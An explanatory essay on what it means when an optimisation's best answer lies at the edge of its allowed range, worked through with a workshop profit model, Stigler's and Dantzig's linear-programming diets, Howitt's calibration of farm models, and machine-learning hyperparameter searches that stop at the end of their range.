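# When an optimum at the edge of the search space shows that the objective is wrong

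## What it means for an optimum to lie on a boundary

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best choice among those that a problem allows. The *objective* is the quantity to maximise or minimise, such as a profit, a weight or the error of a forecast. The *feasible set* contains every choice that satisfies the constraints. An *interior optimum* is a best choice that lies inside this set and touches none of its limits. A *boundary optimum* lies on at least one limit, and it is also a *corner solution* if several limits meet there. Diets that consist of a single food and motors that always run at full power are boundary optima. Such extreme answers often come from a problem that was set up wrongly, but many correct problems have them too.

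Two well-known rules conflict on where an optimum is likely to lie. The eighth law in the University of Maryland Space Systems Laboratory's *Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design* is "In nature, the optimum is almost always in the middle somewhere". Akin, who has taught spacecraft design for decades, also advises distrusting anyone who places the optimum at an extreme point. In linear programming, however, where the objective and all the constraints are linear, a theorem guarantees that any problem with a best answer has at least one at a corner.

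Cook (2015), in *Natural optima occur in the middle*, suggested that nature is often close to linear over some useful range, but curves enough at the ends of the range to pull the optimum back from them. An optimum at an extreme may therefore mean that something unrealistic in the model pushed it there.

Whether a function peaks at the edge of a region depends on how far the range extends compared with the point where returns start to fall. A straight line that rises from 0 to 4 peaks at 4, and it still does if you bend it slightly without creating a downward slope. A half-joking proof of Akin's law by a reader of Cook's post therefore fails. The reader argued that a continuous function picked at random should almost always peak inside a region, because the edge has fewer dimensions than the inside. Another reader suggested, more plausibly, that people only call something an optimisation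 problem when the answer isn't obvious, so the boring cases with extreme answers go unnoticed. If that is right, "almost always" describes the problems that engineers find interesting more than it describes nature.

### The conditions at a limit

Suppose that a variable $x$ may take any value from $a$ to $b$, and that the aim is to maximise a smooth objective $f(x)$. At an interior optimum the slope of $f$ must be zero, since otherwise a small step one way or the other would improve matters. At the upper limit $b$ the slope may be positive, because the step that would help is forbidden. It can't be negative, because then a step back would help. At the lower limit the signs reverse. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions gather these cases into one statement by giving each limit a number, its *multiplier*:

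$$f'(x^*) = \mu_b - \mu_a, \qquad \mu_a,\ \mu_b \ge 0, \qquad a \le x^* \le b,$$

$$\mu_b\,(b - x^*) = 0, \qquad \mu_a\,(x^* - a) = 0.$$

The second line, called complementary slackness, requires a multiplier to be zero wherever its limit is not reached. William Karush had such results in 1939, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker presented theirs in 1950, according to Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory*.

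In general, the conditions hold at an optimum only if the constraints meet a regularity requirement, but simple upper and lower bounds always meet it. Conversely, if $f$ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as $x$ grows, then any point that satisfies the conditions solves the problem. Osborne proves this for many variables. If $f$ is not concave, such a point may only be better than its neighbours.

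A constraint's multiplier is the rate at which the objective would improve if someone loosened the limit slightly, which is why economists call it a *shadow price*. A constraint is *binding* if it holds with equality at the optimum and removing it would change the answer. Osborne points out that a constraint can hold with equality while its multiplier is zero, so equality alone does not make a constraint binding.

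### One problem with and without its cost term

Suppose a workshop makes $x$ units a day. It earns 10 per unit, and its total cost is $x^2$, which rises steeply as overtime and breakdowns increase. Profit is $10x - x^2$, and its slope, $10 - 2x$, is zero at $x = 5$, where profit reaches its maximum of 25.

If $x$ is now restricted to the range from 0 to 4, the slope at 4 is still 2, so the optimiser stops there, with a profit of 24 and a multiplier of 2. Nothing is wrong with the objective, and raising the limit would increase profit. The multiplier predicts the increase well only for small changes, because it comes from a straight-line approximation at the optimum. A limit of 4.1 adds 0.19, close to the predicted 0.2, while a limit of 5 adds only 1 instead of the predicted 2. *Constrained Gradient-Based Optimization*, a textbook chapter on these methods, also warns that the size of a multiplier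 depends on the units. If the workshop's output is counted in tens, the same multiplier becomes 20.

Suppose next that the modeller forgets the cost term and maximises $10x$. The slope is 10 everywhere, so the optimum is whatever upper limit the modeller set, and the multiplier is always 10.

| Upper limit | Answer, correct objective | Multiplier | Answer, cost forgotten | Multiplier | True profit at that answer |
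|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 10 | −200 |

With the limit at 4, both objectives have their optimum at 4, which is the best answer available. Its position on the boundary doesn't show which objective produced it. The forgotten cost also does no harm yet, because the tight limit protects the workshop from the modeller's mistake. With the limit at 20, the correct objective has its optimum at 5, while the faulty one has its optimum at 20, where it gives a profit of 200 instead of the true loss of 200. Widening the range on paper therefore exposes the error safely, whereas doing so in a real workshop would lose money.

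The size of a multiplier can also help, but only if the reader knows roughly what the answer should be. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Fixing Improperly Working Models*, deliberately introduced an error into a small farm model by entering a yield of 1,000 pounds of pork per hog. In the solution, an extra acre of land was worth 2,680 dollars and a bushel of corn 24 dollars, although corn sold for 2.50. They traced the land's value to the corn, and the corn's value to the hogs that ate it, which led them to the impossible yield. Recalculating with 150 pounds, which the same chapter treats as reasonable, gives land a value of 200 dollars an acre, with soybeans in place of corn. The farm uses up its land in both versions, so the binding constraint alone could not have exposed the error.

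### Six ways to end up at a limit

An optimiser's answer can lie on a boundary because the objective lacks a term, a constraint is missing, the modeller set a search limit badly, or the model doesn't hold in the region the optimiser reached. These four are *specification errors*, or mistakes in how the problem is stated. The optimiser may also have failed, or noise may have distorted the result. Or the problem may be stated correctly, and its best answer may really be extreme. Only the missing term is strictly an error in the objective, so an answer on the boundary doesn't by itself show that the objective is wrong.

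A missing term leaves the optimiser with a *proxy objective*, one that stands in for what the designer wants but differs from it. *Optimization and constraint*, a chapter of a calculus textbook, gives an example in which a missing constraint initially hides the missing term. A box made by cutting a square of side $x$ from each corner of a square sheet of cardboard with edge $y$ and folding up the flaps has volume $x(y-2x)^2$. The volume peaks in a corner of the plot, at $x = 10$ and $y = 0$, which describes a box with ten-inch walls made from no cardboard. This happens because the formula squares a negative width and no constraint requires $y$ to exceed $2x$. Adding that constraint moves the peak to $y = 30$, where the plot stops. Extending the plot makes the best box larger without limit, because the objective doesn't penalise using more cardboard.

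Adding the price doesn't settle the matter either. If cardboard costs 3 cents per square inch and volume earns 1 cent per cubic inch, a large enough sheet still wins, since volume grows with the cube of the edge and the cost only with the square. A missing term has to grow fast enough to catch up with the rest of the objective before it can produce an interior optimum. (Presumably nobody pays by the cubic inch for a box the size of a house, but that fact is missing from the objective too.)

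A missing constraint can produce the same optimum as a missing cost. Suppose the workshop does earn a flat 10 per unit, with no rising cost, but has machines for only 12 units a day, and the modeller left that limit out. The model's optimum is again 20 units, with a multiplier of 10, even though the objective is now correct.

The pure form of this trouble is an *unbounded* problem, in which the objective can improve forever. GAMS's *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020), a newsletter from the makers of a modelling language, suggests imposing very large artificial limits and seeing which variables reach them. In its example the objective is $3X_1 - X_2 + X_3$, with $X_1 = X_2$ and $X_3 \le 20$. Under the artificial limits $X_1$ and $X_2$ rise to ten billion while $X_3$ stays at 20. This shows which variables are involved, but not what the mistake is. GAMS offers both explanations,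 a constraint that the modeller omitted or a cost that should rise (or revenue that should fall) with volume. FICO's *Unboundedness*, a page from another solver's manual, adds wrong signs and confusing maximising with minimising. Choosing between these explanations takes knowledge of the situation being modelled, which the solver's output doesn't contain.

The third kind of specification error depends on where a limit came from. A *search limit* is a bound that the modeller set for convenience and could move. A *real limit* comes from physics, law, a budget or a stated requirement. Suppose the optimiser stops at the workshop's limit of 4. If that limit was a first guess at a sensible range, it was badly placed and should be widened. If the workshop can get only 4 units of steel, then 4 is the right answer. The optimiser returns the same number and multiplier in both cases, so its output can't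 show which kind of limit it reached.

The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) advises basing bounds on physical limits and re-examining any bound that a variable reaches. The bound may turn out to be necessary, as in the book's example of a lower bound on thickness in a structure designed for minimum weight. Without it, the best design would have negative thickness and therefore negative weight.

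Cook's remark about curvature best fits the fourth case, a model used outside its valid range. Suppose someone measured the workshop's profit only up to $x = 0.5$ and drew the line $10x$ through the results. In that range the line overstates the profit by at most about 5 per cent. At $x = 20$ it is out by 400. The formula is the same as when the modeller forgot the cost, so the two errors are similar, but here the modeller asked for the right quantity and the error is in the approximation. The remedies also differ slightly. The modeller can measure further out and improve the model, or keep the search where the model holds. The second is a good reason for a search limit, and an answer on that limit means that more measurements are needed.

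An optimiser can also end at a bound because of its own bias rather than anything in the problem. *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (Kudela, Bäck and van Stein, 2026) describes how researchers test for this. They run an optimiser many times on a function that assigns a random value to every point, so that no region is better than another, and check whether the final answers spread evenly over the range. In one illustration, the outermost slices of the range held about 1.65 times as many answers as an even spread would put there. The two most common biases are toward the bounds and toward the centre, so an interior answer can also result from bias.

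Bayesian optimisation, a method for objectives that take a lot of time or money to evaluate, has a milder version of the problem. It fits a statistical model to the points tried so far, then picks the next point where the predicted value is good or very uncertain. In high dimensions the data lie far apart and mostly near the boundary, and according to *BOCK* (2018), the model's uncertainty tends to be highest there, so the search moves outward. If the measurements are noisy, one of the many readings taken at the edge can be good by chance and look like the optimum.

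In *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (2017), Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues countered the drift towards the edge with made-up data. Whenever the search proposes a point within about 1 per cent of the edge, their program doesn't test it, but records that the objective gets worse in that direction. They assume that people set generous ranges, so the true optimum is probably not on the edge. This is roughly Akin's law, and like the law it fails when the optimum really is on the edge. They therefore also built a version that can withdraw the made-up data if the search keeps returning to the same spot.

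When the objective is smooth, checking the optimality conditions reveals many such failures. If an optimiser working on $10x - x^2$ over the range from 0 to 8 returns 8, the slope there is −6, and the upper limit would need a negative multiplier, which the conditions forbid. If the slope isn't available, a similar check is to try a point slightly inside the limit. Here the profit is higher at 7.9 (16.59) than at 8 (16).

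Correct problems with extreme answers are common. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Design Optimization* states that optimal designs often, though not always, lie where several constraints meet. One of Cook's readers noticed that Akin's own list supports this. Under its thirteenth law, nothing justifies making a design better than its requirements demand, and a design that just meets a requirement sits on a boundary.

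A budget can also put an optimum on a boundary. In *Optimization and constraint*, a manager has 5.5 million dollars to divide between workers and equipment for a new factory. More of either always raises output, so the best plan spends the whole budget and yields production worth 7.1 million. A budget of 6 million would raise that to 7.7 million, so each extra dollar adds about 1.20 dollars of production, which is a multiplier of 1.2. The manager's plan is right as long as the budget stays fixed, but the multiplier alone doesn't justify raising the budget. The company set a limit because it has other uses for the money, and the manager's objective leaves those out. In a sense, then, even this objective lacks a term, and the budget substitutes for it.

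## Linear programming: cheap diets and one-crop farms

In linear programming, sound and faulty models both have their optimum at a corner. The corner can become evidence of a mistake once someone looks at what the solution contains or compares it with what people do.

### Why there is an optimal corner

A linear program is the problem of choosing amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that make a weighted sum $c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n$ as small or as large as possible, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same amounts. In a diet problem, $x_j$ is the amount of food $j$ and $c_j$ is its price. Each constraint sets a minimum total for one nutrient, and no amount may be negative.

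Suppose an optimum isn't at a corner. Then you can move a little way in both directions along some straight line through it without violating a constraint. The objective changes at a constant rate along any straight line. If that rate weren't zero, one of the two directions would improve the objective, and the point wouldn't be optimal. So the rate is zero, and you can move along the line without changing the objective until you reach another constraint. Every constraint that held with equality at the start still does, and now one more does too. Repeating this eventually takes you to a corner that is as good as the point you started from.

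The argument needs a feasible set with corners, since otherwise the slide might never end. For example, if $y$ must lie between 0 and 1 while $x$ can be anything, the feasible set is an endless strip with no corners, even though $y$ has a maximum of 1. Problems whose variables can't be negative always have corners if they have any feasible point. The theorem shows only that at least one optimum is at a corner. If two corners are both optimal, so is every point on the line segment between them.

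Suppose a problem has $n$ variables and $m$ constraints, plus the constraints that stop each variable from going below zero. At most $m$ variables are non-zero at a corner. This is because at least $n$ of all these constraints hold with equality there, and the $m$ constraints supply at most $m$ of the equalities. The other equalities, at least $n - m$ of them, each set a variable to zero.

Suppose a diet meets nine nutrient minimums with ten foods. Because there are more foods than nutrients, there is always a swap among the foods that changes none of the nutrient totals. Repeating the swap in whichever direction doesn't raise the cost eventually removes one food, leaving a diet of nine foods that still meets every minimum.

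### Stigler's five foods

In 1945 the economist George Stigler published an estimate of the lowest cost of meeting nine nutritional minimums from 77 foods. An optimal corner contains at most nine of the foods. Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, a tutorial for the company's optimisation software, gives an optimum that uses five and costs 39.66 dollars a year at 1939 prices. At the listed prices, that buys about 378 pounds of dried navy beans, 299 of flour, 111 of cabbage, 23 of spinach and less than 3 of beef liver.

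The diet has five foods because only five of the nine minimums hold with equality: calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C. The diet exceeds the other four (it contains five times the required iron), and each minimum it exceeds reduces the number of foods it can have by one. Bassi (1976) found the same pattern with 16 requirements and July 1975 prices. The cheapest diet had seven foods and met seven of the requirements at exactly 100 per cent.

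Stigler had no method for solving such problems, so he worked by trial and elimination. *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) records that his diet cost 39.93 dollars and included evaporated milk instead of the liver in the true optimum. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days on the same data, using the new simplex method, which moves from corner to corner. They reduced the cost to 39.69 dollars.

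Stigler's model was working properly when it produced a diet of beans and flour, though he wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". He wanted to know what nutrition alone would cost, so he deliberately left out taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. He thought these explained why professional dietitians' low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive.

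A corner doesn't have to look extreme. In *Optimized Diet*, a section of their textbook on linear programming, Matoušek and Gärtner add vegetables to the dishes of an imaginary snack bar to meet minimums for vitamin A, vitamin C and fibre. The cheapest addition is 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 of cabbage and 290 of pickled cucumber. It includes all three available foods but is still a corner, because it meets all three minimums exactly. Matoušek and Gärtner doubt that it would pass another inspection, and suggest limiting the cucumber.

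### Dantzig's vinegar

Matoušek and Gärtner also retell a story, "whose truth is not entirely out of the question", about George Dantzig, who devised the simplex method. When he got access to an electronic computer, he tried to optimise his own diet. The first solution contained several litres of vinegar a day. He removed vinegar from the data, and the next solution contained about 200 bouillon cubes.

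Dantzig told the story himself in a 1990 essay, which Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes at length. His account makes it more likely that something like this happened, although he wrote it almost forty years later and gives the amount of vinegar as 500 gallons instead of a few litres. He wanted to lose weight without feeling hungry, so he limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and maximised fullness, measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. His table of more than 500 foods listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so each gallon counted as more than eight pounds of solid food.

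The menu included the bouillon cubes because the model had no limit on salt. Dantzig tried dissolving four of them in a cup of hot water, had to spit it out, and asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no such limit. The doctor answered that most people had enough sense not to eat too much salt. Dantzig then limited himself to three cubes a day, and by his account this was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began. The next menu had two pounds of bran a day, which his wife, Anne, cut to a couple of cupfuls. The one after that replaced the bran with two pounds of molasses. Anne then took over, borrowing what she liked from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

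Each menu was presumably a corner, but a sensible menu would have been one too. Anne thought the other foods on the first menu were weird but conceivable, and they belonged to the same corner as the vinegar. The 500 gallons of vinegar revealed the mistake, which someone who knows a little about vinegar could notice without knowing any linear programming.

Every repair put an upper bound on a single food, if removing vinegar counts as a bound of zero. A limit on total salt would have restricted bouillon cubes and every other salty food, whereas a limit on cubes leaves the next saltiest food available. The bran and the molasses suggest that the objective was also wrong. Dry weight is a proxy for fullness, and some dense, dry food will always score highest on it, whichever foods Dantzig restricts.

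Bounds make diets more varied because, by the counting rule, each additional constraint can bring in one more food. According to Wallingford and Masters (2025), early diet models often had only minimums for a few nutrients, so they produced diets with extreme amounts of a few foods. Later nutrition research provided both minimums and maximums for a wider range of nutrients, and the resulting diets are more diverse and palatable. Those maximums are based on evidence about health, unlike a limit of three bouillon cubes.

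### What a bound costs

The NEOS Guide, a website about optimisation, has a diet model small enough to check by hand. The diet must supply at least 2,000 calories and 5,000 units of vitamin A, with no more than ten servings of any food. The model also sets maximums for both nutrients, but they don't affect the result. The cheapest diet costs $3.15. The last column of the table gives the multiplier on each ten-serving limit, expressed as the saving from allowing one more serving.

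| Food | Cost per serving | Vitamin A | Calories | Servings | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | $0.18 | 107 | 72 | 1.94 | 0 |
| Milk | $0.23 | 500 | 121 | 10 | $0.073 |
| Bread | $0.05 | 0 | 65 | 10 | $0.113 |

An eleventh serving of bread would supply 65 calories, enough to replace nine tenths of a serving of corn. That much corn costs about 16 cents and the bread costs 5, so the swap saves about 11 cents, which is the multiplier for bread. Raising the limits on both milk and bread to 11 should then save about 18.5 cents, but it saves only about 16 because the diet runs out of corn to replace before the swaps are complete.

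Without the limits, the cheapest diet is 10 servings of milk and about 12 of bread, at $2.91, with no corn. The limits therefore raise the cost by 24 cents and bring corn into the diet. The ten-serving limit is only the default in the website's form and has no nutritional basis. But suppose someone knows what an eleventh serving of bread would save and still refuses it. Then avoiding that serving must be worth at least 11 cents to them. In that case, the multiplier on an artificial bound is a rough estimate of a term missing from the objective.

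Variety can cost much more than this. *Diet lecture*, by Dominguez Velad, gives an example with eight kinds of packaged dinner and a week's requirement of four vitamins. The optimum is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese, which cost 88.20 dollars in total. Requiring between 2 and 10 packages of every dinner, along with limits on calories and sodium, leaves no solution. Raising the sodium limit from 40,000 to 50,000 milligrams allows one, but it costs 118.06 dollars, about a third more than the macaroni.

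### Programs with no optimum

A linear program is unbounded when its feasible set extends endlessly in some direction and the objective keeps improving in that direction. The feasible set of Stigler's diet program is endless, since nothing in the model stops a person from buying more beans, but the program still has an optimum because buying more only adds to the cost.

Such a direction is a list of changes that someone could repeat without limit. Suppose a modeller removes the ten-serving limits from the model with corn, milk and bread, and forgets to require that corn can't be negative. Giving up one serving of corn saves 18 cents. Replacing its vitamin A and calories takes about 0.21 of a serving of milk and 0.71 of a serving of bread, which together cost 8.5 cents. Each swap therefore saves 9.5 cents, and because corn can go below zero, the swaps can go on forever, as though the household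 were selling corn it didn't have. A modeller who sees "less corn, more milk and bread" in the solver's output should find the missing requirement quickly.

An unbounded program is better evidence of a specification error than any corner, because no real household can earn unlimited money by eating negative amounts of corn. The problem must be misstated somewhere, even if, as in the GAMS example, the direction in which it is unbounded doesn't show where. The ten-serving limits would have hidden this mistake, because ten servings each of milk and bread still leave the diet 140 calories short. The optimum therefore includes 1.94 servings of corn whether or not the model allows negative amounts.

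Presumably, only the calorie limit kept Dantzig's diet to 500 gallons of vinegar. If his table had also listed vinegar as having no calories, that limit would not have capped the amount.

### Farms with too few crops

The counting rule causes more trouble when the model is supposed to describe what people do. Agricultural economists use linear programs to predict how farmers will respond to a new subsidy or a water shortage. A model of a region might include thirty crops but only a few constraints justified by data, such as land, irrigation water and sales quotas. Its optimum then has only a few crops, far fewer than farmers in the region actually grow.

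Howitt (1991), in *Positive Mathematical Programming*, traced the problem to the data. Modellers usually know only a crop's average yield and average cost per hectare, and a linear model treats every further hectare as average. In practice, the next hectare of wheat may be on worse soil, or need overtime and machinery that is already busy at harvest. It also makes the farm more dependent on the price of wheat. In his view, labour and machinery rarely impose a hard limit. They get more expensive beyond a certain point, and the linear model has no term for that increase.

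Modellers had long dealt with overspecialised answers by adding bounds. Some kept each crop within a range around its past area, and others imposed crop rotations. Howitt objected that a tightly bounded model can only return what the bounds allow, and that bounds chosen to match one year are often inappropriate once policy changes. Schmid and Sinabell (2005), in *Using the Positive Mathematical Programming Method to Calibrate Linear Programming Models*, describe an alternative that McCarl proposed in 1982. It restricts the model to weighted averages of crop mixes that farmers have grown, on the grounds that past choices already reflect farm-level limits that the modeller can't see.

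### Howitt's three steps

Howitt's own method, *positive mathematical programming*, uses bounds temporarily to measure what the objective lacks. ("Positive" means describing what people do rather than what they should do.) Suppose a district has 100 hectares. Wheat earns 300 per hectare after costs and barley earns 250. Farmers plant 60 hectares of wheat and 40 of barley.

Land is the only constraint, so the linear model's optimum is a single crop, 100 hectares of wheat, which earns 30,000. The farmers' own plan earns 28,000. Either they are giving up 2,000 a year or, as Howitt's method assumes, the model has left something out.

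In the first step the modeller adds a cap on each crop, very slightly above the area that farmers planted. The optimum is now 60 hectares of wheat and 40 of barley. An extra hectare of land would go to barley, so the multiplier on land is 250. The cap on wheat has a multiplier of 50, because one more hectare of wheat would displace a hectare of barley and gain $300 - 250$. The cap on barley has a multiplier of zero. (The slight excess matters. With caps at exactly 60 and 40, both caps and the land limit would hold with equality at once, and the multipliers wouldn't be unique.)

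The second step turns the 50 into a cost. If farmers stop at 60 hectares without any cap, then the 60th hectare of wheat must carry a hidden cost of about 50. The simplest cost that does this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{50}{60}\,x^2,$$

where $x$ is the area of wheat. Its slope is $\tfrac{50}{60}x$, which equals 50 at $x = 60$.

In the third step the modeller removes the caps and maximises

$$300x - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{50}{60}\,x^2 + 250\,(100 - x).$$

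The slope is $50 - \tfrac{50}{60}x$, which is zero at $x = 60$. The model now reproduces the farmers' plan with no bound except the land, and the areas change smoothly if prices change.

### One harvest, many cost functions

The new term also adds a cost of 1,500 at 60 hectares, which lowers the model's total profit to 26,500, although the farmers earned 28,000. Howitt had used this kind of term in earlier work and dropped it for that reason. His 1991 version doubles the slope of the hidden cost to $\tfrac{100}{60}$ and subtracts 50 from the cost of every hectare. The first hectares of wheat are then cheaper than average and the last ones more expensive. The average margin stays at 300, and the optimum is again 60 and 40 hectares.

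Both versions fit the observation exactly, but their other predictions differ. The table shows the area of wheat, in hectares, as the margin on barley rises.

| Barley margin | Linear model | Linear model with caps | Hidden cost, slope 50/60 | Hidden cost, slope 100/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 260 | 100 | 60 | 48 | 54 |
| 290 | 100 | 60 | 12 | 36 |
| 310 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 24 |

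The plain linear model keeps the whole district in wheat until barley becomes more profitable, then switches all of it to barley. The capped model returns last year's plan at any of these prices. The two models with a hidden cost are more realistic, but a subsidy of 10 per hectare for barley moves twice as much land in one as in the other. Any other positive slope for the hidden cost would also fit the data, with a matching adjustment to the cost of every hectare, because one harvest shows how farmers divided their land but not how they would react to a new price.

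The shortage of equations grows with the number of crops. Heckelei and Wolff (2003) pointed out in *Estimation of constrained optimisation models for agricultural supply analysis* that a general quadratic cost for $N$ crops has $N + N(N+1)/2$ unknowns, while the first step supplies only $N$ equations. That means five unknowns and two equations for two crops, and 299 unknowns and 23 equations for 23 crops.

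They also objected that the first step values land at the average margin of the least profitable crop, in this case 250 for barley. If barley's costs also rise with area, its 40th hectare may earn only 200. Land is then worth 200 at the margin, and the hidden cost of the 60th hectare of wheat is 100, not 50. The first step doesn't allow for this, so the error carries over into the second, however many years of data the modeller has.

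Heckelei and Wolff proposed skipping the first step. Their method uses the optimality conditions of the final model, including its curved costs, to estimate the costs and the value of land together from many observations. They tested it on simulated three-crop farms whose true costs they knew, repeating each test 1,000 times. The estimates improved with more observations, and their average error was already negligible with 20. This shows that the method can recover curved costs if farms have them, but not that farms do have them.

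The more common reply has been to use outside evidence on how strongly farmers respond to prices. If earlier studies found that an extra 10 per hectare for barley moves 6 hectares out of wheat, the slope must be $\tfrac{100}{60}$, and the ambiguity in the example disappears. Howitt's paper already allowed for this. Heckelei, Britz and Zhang (2012), in *Positive Mathematical Programming Approaches*, reviewed the models that policy analysts were using regularly and found that most relied on such evidence, although the source of the figures was often undocumented. Only two models used costs estimated even partly from data. Many still used the original first step, despite its known bias.

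Some evidence suggests that this kind of tuning helps. Heckelei and colleagues discuss one group that chose the strength of response in its farm model based on how well the model forecast from one period to another. This version predicted data not used for fitting better than the standard method did.

Nobody had a good answer to the more basic question of what the hidden cost consists of. Heckelei and colleagues found only one interpretation that fits the usual quadratic form naturally, which is that farmers grow a mix of crops to reduce risk. The hidden cost could also represent labour and capital, which many of the models leave out, but this interpretation is hard to defend for the models that include both. The answer matters in practice because, if the hidden cost is extra fertiliser on poor soil, an estimate of pollution based on average fertiliser use per hectare will be wrong even though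 the crop areas are right.

### When a mixture of crops is evidence

Howitt used the counting rule to argue against the linear model. If farmers grow $n$ crops and the modeller can justify only $m$ binding constraints, then, leaving aside exact ties, the profits from at least $n - m$ of the crops must be non-linear. So a corner solution does become evidence of a missing term when the people being modelled aren't at a corner, though it can be hard to tell whether they are.

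Suppose a rule against crop disease forbids wheat on more than 60 per cent of the land. Then 60 hectares of wheat and 40 of barley is itself a corner, the linear objective is correct, and the multiplier of 50 is the price of obeying the rule. Howitt thought rotations were seldom so rigid. A single harvest can't show whether the limit is fixed, but the response to a change in prices could. A fixed limit is the better explanation if farmers still plant 60 hectares of wheat when barley's margin rises to 260, while a rising cost is the better explanation if they cut back to 54 or 48.

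A district can also grow a mixture of crops that no individual farmer chose. For example, a district might have 100 farms of one hectare each, 60 on soil that favours wheat and 40 on soil that favours barley. Every farmer plants one crop and is at a corner, but the district has 60 hectares of wheat and 40 of barley. The district model is still wrong because it treats all the land as the same, but a linear model with two kinds of soil would be right for every farm.

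The comparison also assumes that farmers already do what is best for them. Schmid and Sinabell state that Howitt's method rests on this assumption. If the 40 hectares of barley are there out of habit, the multiplier of 50 measures the habit, and it would be a mistake to add it to the model as a cost. Linear programs were first used in agriculture to advise farmers, and a plan worth 2,000 more than the current one may simply be a better plan.

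Stigler's diet is a similar case. Most people eat more than nine foods, so his model would predict their purchases poorly. But he used it to calculate how little they could spend, and what they actually buy isn't evidence against that calculation.

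## Hyperparameter searches that end at the limit of their range

As a hyperparameter increases, results usually improve and then get worse, and the search range is often a guess. A best result at the edge of that range therefore usually suggests a badly placed search limit rather than a wrong objective. In a linear program, by contrast, an optimum at a corner isn't evidence of a mistake, because a correct model has an optimal corner too.

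A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone chooses before training a model, instead of letting training adjust it. Examples include the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step changes the model, and the strength of *regularisation*, which is any technique that discourages a model from memorising its training examples. A *trial* is one training run with one combination of settings, and the *search space* is all the combinations the search may try. The objective is normally the error on *validation data*, which are examples the model doesn't train on.

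### The playbook's check

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of its Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, recommends plotting each finished trial's lowest validation error against one hyperparameter at a time, such as the learning rate. If the best trials on one of these *axis plots* cluster near one end of the range, the range is probably too narrow. Google then advises extending the range in that direction and searching again until the best trial is no longer close to an edge.

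A cluster of trials is better evidence than a single trial, because two runs with identical settings can give noticeably different results. At this stage, Google also prefers *quasi-random search*, which spreads the trials evenly over the space. It recommends Bayesian optimisation only once the best trial lies well inside the search space.

The table shows invented numbers for two models. The first sweep stops at a learning rate of 0.001, and the second extends the range to 0.03.

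| Learning rate | Sweep | Error, model A | Error, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | First | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 0.0001 | First | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| 0.0003 | First | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | First | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.003 | Second | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.01 | Second | 7.6% | Diverges |
| 0.03 | Second | 9.5% | Diverges |

In the first sweep, both models do best at the upper limit of the range, and the last increase to reach it lowers the error by 1.3 points. That figure is a rough multiplier for the limit, though the next increase lowers the error by only 0.7. Widening the range once is enough for model A, because its error rises on both sides of 0.003.

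Model B also does best at 0.003, but at higher learning rates its training diverges, which means that the error blows up instead of settling. Google calls such trials infeasible. If the best trials lie right beside a region where every trial diverges, it suspects that instability is keeping the model from using higher learning rates. Widening the range further won't help, so in that sense the limit is real. But it depends on how the engineers set up the training, and they can often move it, for example by raising the learning rate gradually over the first steps. (If a large share of all trials diverge, Google warns, the cause may be a bug in the training code.)

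On a logarithmic scale, the two sweeps together cover twice the range of the first, so the same number of trials spread across both would be half as dense. But the worst result of widening the range is usually a few wasted runs.

### Comparisons that a narrow range decides

A badly placed limit does more damage when someone is comparing two methods. Suppose model A's results come from one training algorithm, and a rival algorithm reaches its lowest error, 7.4 per cent, at a learning rate of 0.0003. If both sweeps stop at 0.001, the first algorithm's best error is 7.8 per cent, so the rival wins. With the wider range, the first algorithm reaches 7.1 per cent and wins instead. Checking only the winner of the narrower sweep would not reveal the problem, because the rival's best learning rate lies inside the range.

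*A Playbook for Tuning Deep Learning Models*, a set of lecture notes based on Google's advice, describes a case that Choi and colleagues studied in 2019. Earlier comparisons had found that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training algorithm, beat the more elaborate Adam. This was odd because more general algorithms can in theory imitate simpler ones, so with the right settings they should do at least as well. The comparisons had often tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. When Choi and colleagues tuned those too, the differences mostly shrank or disappeared.

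A hyperparameter left at its default value is in effect searched over a range of zero width. Every trial is at the edge of that range, so an axis plot puts all the points in one vertical line and can't show whether a higher or lower value would be better. The playbook's check therefore misses poorly chosen defaults.

### An automatic warning

scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, performs a similar check by itself when it fits a *Gaussian process*. This is a statistical model that draws a curve through data and gives an uncertainty at every point, and Bayesian optimisation commonly relies on it. Part of the model, the *kernel*, describes how strongly the values at two points are related. One of its parameters, the *length scale*, sets how far apart the points must be before the relationship fades.

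After fitting, the program compares each kernel parameter with the bounds that the user set, but it skips any parameter that the user fixed. If a parameter has practically reached its upper bound, a warning appears that ends: "Increasing the bound and calling fit again may find a better value." (Statistical software has a related warning, about singular fits.)

Following the advice to raise the bound would be a mistake in scikit-learn's documentation example *Ability of Gaussian process regression (GPR) to estimate data noise-level*. The data are 20 noisy readings of a sine wave over a range of 5 units. From a poor starting point, the fit ends with a length scale of 1,000, which is the upper bound. The resulting curve is almost horizontal and treats the whole wave as noise, and a higher bound would only flatten it slightly more.

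The bounds were fine, but the optimiser had stopped at the worse of two local optima. From a better starting point, with the same bounds, it finds a length scale of 0.57 and the model follows the wave. The data are about 160 times as probable under this model. Ten random restarts also find the better optimum, even when the first attempt begins at the poor starting point. The program detects when a parameter has reached its bound, but it can't distinguish a tight bound from a failed search, and its warning is written for a tight bound.

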